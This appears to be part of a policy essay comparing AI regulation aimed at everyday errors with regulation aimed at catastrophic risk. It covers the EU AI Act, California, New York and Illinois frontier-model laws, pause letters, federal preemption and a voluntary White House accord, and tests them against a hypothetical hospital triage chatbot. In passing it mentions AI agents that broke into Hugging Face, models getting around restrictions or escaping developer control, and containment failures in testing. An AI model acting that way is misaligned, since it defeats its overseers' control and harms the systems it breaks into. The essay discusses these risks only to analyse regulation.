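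In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and two other groups also proposed that companies should have to show at every stage that their systems aren't harmful. They wanted governments to ban some uses, such as software that claims to read people's emotions. At a summit in Britain that year, AI Now's co-director, Amba Kak, praised the biggest developers' promises to test models before release, but warned that working closely with them risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to AI Now Institute's *Global Leaders Commit to Pre-Deployment AI Safety Testing*.

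Some people in the industry, as well as its critics, support regulating how AI is used. At the Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for different rules for different uses and against a new agency, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would welcome an agency that licensed powerful models. Rules about uses can suit a company that builds models, because its customers then share the work of complying.

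### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what the critics want. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits, and emergency patient triage. Makers of systems for these uses must manage their risks, use suitable data, keep records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For most of the listed uses, however, the maker checks its own compliance, which is a much weaker requirement than having to convince an agency like the FDA.

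Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a fairly weak safeguard, though, since teaching Skitka's students about the bias only partly helped them. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to count how many errors the overseers catch.

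Most of these duties were supposed to start in August 2026. That July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. The delay may produce better rules, but until the duties take effect, anyone these systems harm will have to rely on other laws.

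The AI Act also includes rules of the kind the advocates want. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. So a government can regulate both uses and models, although the EU has been slower to apply its rules on uses.

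### State laws on the most powerful models

The advocates have had more success in American states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it, including its intended uses. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish the results of their risk assessments and a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

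The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), it means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

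New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is very similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that auditors must have expertise in the safety of these models and no financial conflicts of interest, and that companies must publish a redacted version of each audit report.

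Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have set a national standard in practice, because the biggest developers operate in all three states. The standard is fairly undemanding. No official has to approve a model before release. The Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, so a company could probably pass by faithfully following a mediocre plan.

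Advocates such as Soares think plans and audits are far from enough and want governments to stop the training of more powerful models. A pause would reverse the burden of proof, since developers couldn't continue until someone showed that doing so was safe.

### A hospital chatbot under both sets of rules

Suppose a company with $80 million in annual revenue trains a mid-sized model and uses it to build a chatbot that tells a hospital's patients how urgently they need care. Each year 50,000 patients use it, and 2,000 of them need emergency treatment. The chatbot wrongly tells 100 of those 2,000 (5%) to wait until the next day.

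The three state laws wouldn't cover this chatbot because its model is too small. Even if it ran on one of the largest models, they would probably do little about its mistakes, because a hundred patients harmed one at a time don't count as a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't one of the dangers California lists.

The critics' rules would cover a hospital's triage chatbot if medical use triggered them. The AI Act covers emergency triage, so a company selling the chatbot in Europe would have to comply from December 2027. In the US, coverage would depend on medical-device rules, which mostly don't apply to general chatbots. Marcus's 2023 proposal might not cover it either, because use at one hospital probably wouldn't count as "widespread deployment". But in 2024, according to GeekWire, he told a Seattle audience that he wanted to require approval for any new form of AI with "considerable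 risks". That requirement would be more likely to cover the chatbot.

A regulator could also demand an error rate. If the chatbot recognized 300 emergencies in a row without missing one, its true miss rate would very probably be below 1%. The hospital sees that many emergencies about every eight weeks, but doctors would have to check every patient during the trial to identify them. Nobody can run a similar trial for catastrophes, because that would mean letting several happen. This is a good reason for the state laws to require plans and audits instead of error rates.

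The medical trial wouldn't show, though, whether the chatbot's underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would get around its restrictions if the hospital gave it access to the computer network. Both are less likely with a mid-sized model, but developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed computation threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. A rule about uses can also miss agents that a company is still testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

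### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Musk and Marcus signed it. The letter warned that people could lose control of civilization and that machines could flood the news with untruth. It also called for audits, liability for harm and work to make existing systems more accurate and robust, so a critic could support much of it without believing that superintelligence was close.

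Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the letter within days. Its first footnote cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. The paper called the models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together without understanding them. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated content, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate, and they wanted more attention on the workers those companies were already exploiting.

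Much of this disagreement was about why AI needs regulating. The disagreement about the pause itself was more practical, because stopping the training of larger models would not have fixed the errors in GPT-4, which was already on sale. Others objected that a pause wouldn't work, and none of the leading developers paused. According to Fortune (2023), BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, called the proposal unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

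### The fight over SB 1047

Some critics and advocates both supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut the models down. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Marcus also urged Governor Newsom to sign it, though he thought it wouldn't be nearly enough. Fei-Fei Li opposed it because she expected it to hurt academic researchers and small companies.

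Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting or make critical decisions. The reliability critics make nearly the same objection to the advocates' agenda. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same gap. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how he rebuilt the proposal around transparency. The main change was that SB 53 required much less of the same companies.

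### Who signed the superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely, along with "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute reported in its newsletter that the text had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month.

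Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and prominent skeptic of AI's promise, also signed. He had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by less than 1% over ten years. His signature is consistent with that estimate, since someone can doubt that a technology will arrive soon and still want the public to have a say before it does.

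The statement is easy to sign because its aim is narrow, but it offers the reliability critics very little, since a ban on superintelligence would leave every existing chatbot, welfare program and targeting system as it is. Bender has even less reason to like the statement because she objects to talk of superintelligence.

### Defending state laws

The sides have cooperated most broadly against federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Kak testified against the idea, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warns of catastrophe, opposed it in the *New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

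The administration then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes an executive order from December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC thinks a president has no power to cancel state laws.

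Colorado backed down before any court decided that question. In 2024 it had passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced that law in May 2026 with one that relies mostly on notifying people. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The change was a serious loss for the critics, because the 2024 law was one of the few in the US that regulated AI by its use across many fields.

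On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and the right of states to go further. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. Neither Marcus nor AI Now signed, though they may simply not have been part of the coalition. The letter says AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and its demands mostly concern the most advanced models. It therefore shows consumer groups joining the advocates' campaign more than the two agendas merging.

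The coalition could still split over a compromise. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. Their draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop models, but not how people use AI, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). The advocates would lose much of what they had won in California, New York and Illinois, while critics who care mainly about hospitals and welfare offices would lose much less.

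In November, the National Governors Association proposed a similar division of labor, in which the federal government would oversee national and international risks and states would protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This could work well if Congress passed strong rules for powerful models, but if it blocked the state laws and put little in their place, nobody would regulate those models properly.

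Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, which changed the bargaining. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the proposal, now called the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audits for companies that use AI to help build better AI.

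Under such a minimum standard, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stronger. If a state requires faster incident reports than Congress but weaker audits, a court could reasonably rule either way. At a debate in Washington on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that conflicting state rules were especially expensive for small companies. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, responded to the idea of a three-year freeze by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Congress had not passed a law by then.

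### The White House accord

The administration's alternative is a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI presented the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of protection:

- internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and stop it from hacking other systems
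- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for ignoring it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

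Critics and advocates objected to the accord in similar terms. Marcus summarized it as "We agree not to be regulated", and the safety advocate Jeffrey Ladish wrote that "self-regulation isn't working", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall also said that it lets companies define safety for themselves. The accord could still be useful if insurers or courts treated its four layers as the least a careful company should do. But its stated concerns are hacking and biological and chemical threats, so a company could follow it perfectly and still sell an unreliable medical chatbot.

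In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international oversight body and for developers to cut models off from outside networks during testing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who doubts that it poses an existential threat, didn't sign. According to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), he called the recent incidents engineering failures. His view is still compatible with the proposal to isolate models during testing, because an engineer would fix a containment failure the same way.

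Some groups have gone to court rather than wait for legislators. In November 2026, Public Citizen, the children's advocacy group Heat Initiative and two other organizations asked a California court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Their complaint quotes the companies' own executives on the danger of mass death. If Bender is right that such warnings work as advertising, the complaint is an unusually direct way to use them against the companies. But a court may hesitate to freeze an entire industry over harm that hasn't happened yet.

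### Which measures serve both agendas

| Measure | Everyday errors | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Helps if ordinary harm counts | Helps |
| Independent audits | Helps if auditors test real uses | Helps |
| Limits on what AI can access | Helps | Helps until a system can get around them |
| Approval for each high-risk use | Helps | Helps little |
| Safety plans for the largest models | Helps little | Helps if the plans are good |
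| A pause in training larger models | Doesn't fix existing systems | Helps while it lasts |

The first three measures are the best basis for cooperation, but their details matter. An incident law that counts only events with more than 50 victims won't help a hospital learn from a wrong diagnosis. Lowering that threshold would give regulators many more reports, so they would need a quick way to separate serious near misses from trivial mistakes. The part of Marcus's recall proposal that limits agents' internet access could also serve both agendas.

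A pause creates a more direct conflict. Newer models usually make fewer factual errors, so stopping their development could leave hospitals with less reliable ones for longer. A critic might accept this if developers used the time to improve existing systems, as the 2023 letter asked, but a pause alone wouldn't make them do so.

The two sides may also disagree about openness. Marcus told the Senate that scientists need access to the models, and Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose how they build them. Many advocates worry that publishing too much would help criminals or rival developers copy dangerous abilities. The 400 scientists proposed a register of serious cybersecurity incidents that would become public only over time. That may be a sensible compromise for hacking methods, but there is much less reason to keep a medical chatbot's error rate secret.

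Cost is another source of conflict. Requiring approval for every risky use would cover the hospital chatbot, but a small company might not be able to afford the trials, and the largest developers would gain still more power, as Kak fears. Exempting small companies would avoid this, but the chatbot could then be used without approval. A government could ease the problem by paying for shared tests, though someone would have to keep the test cases secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.
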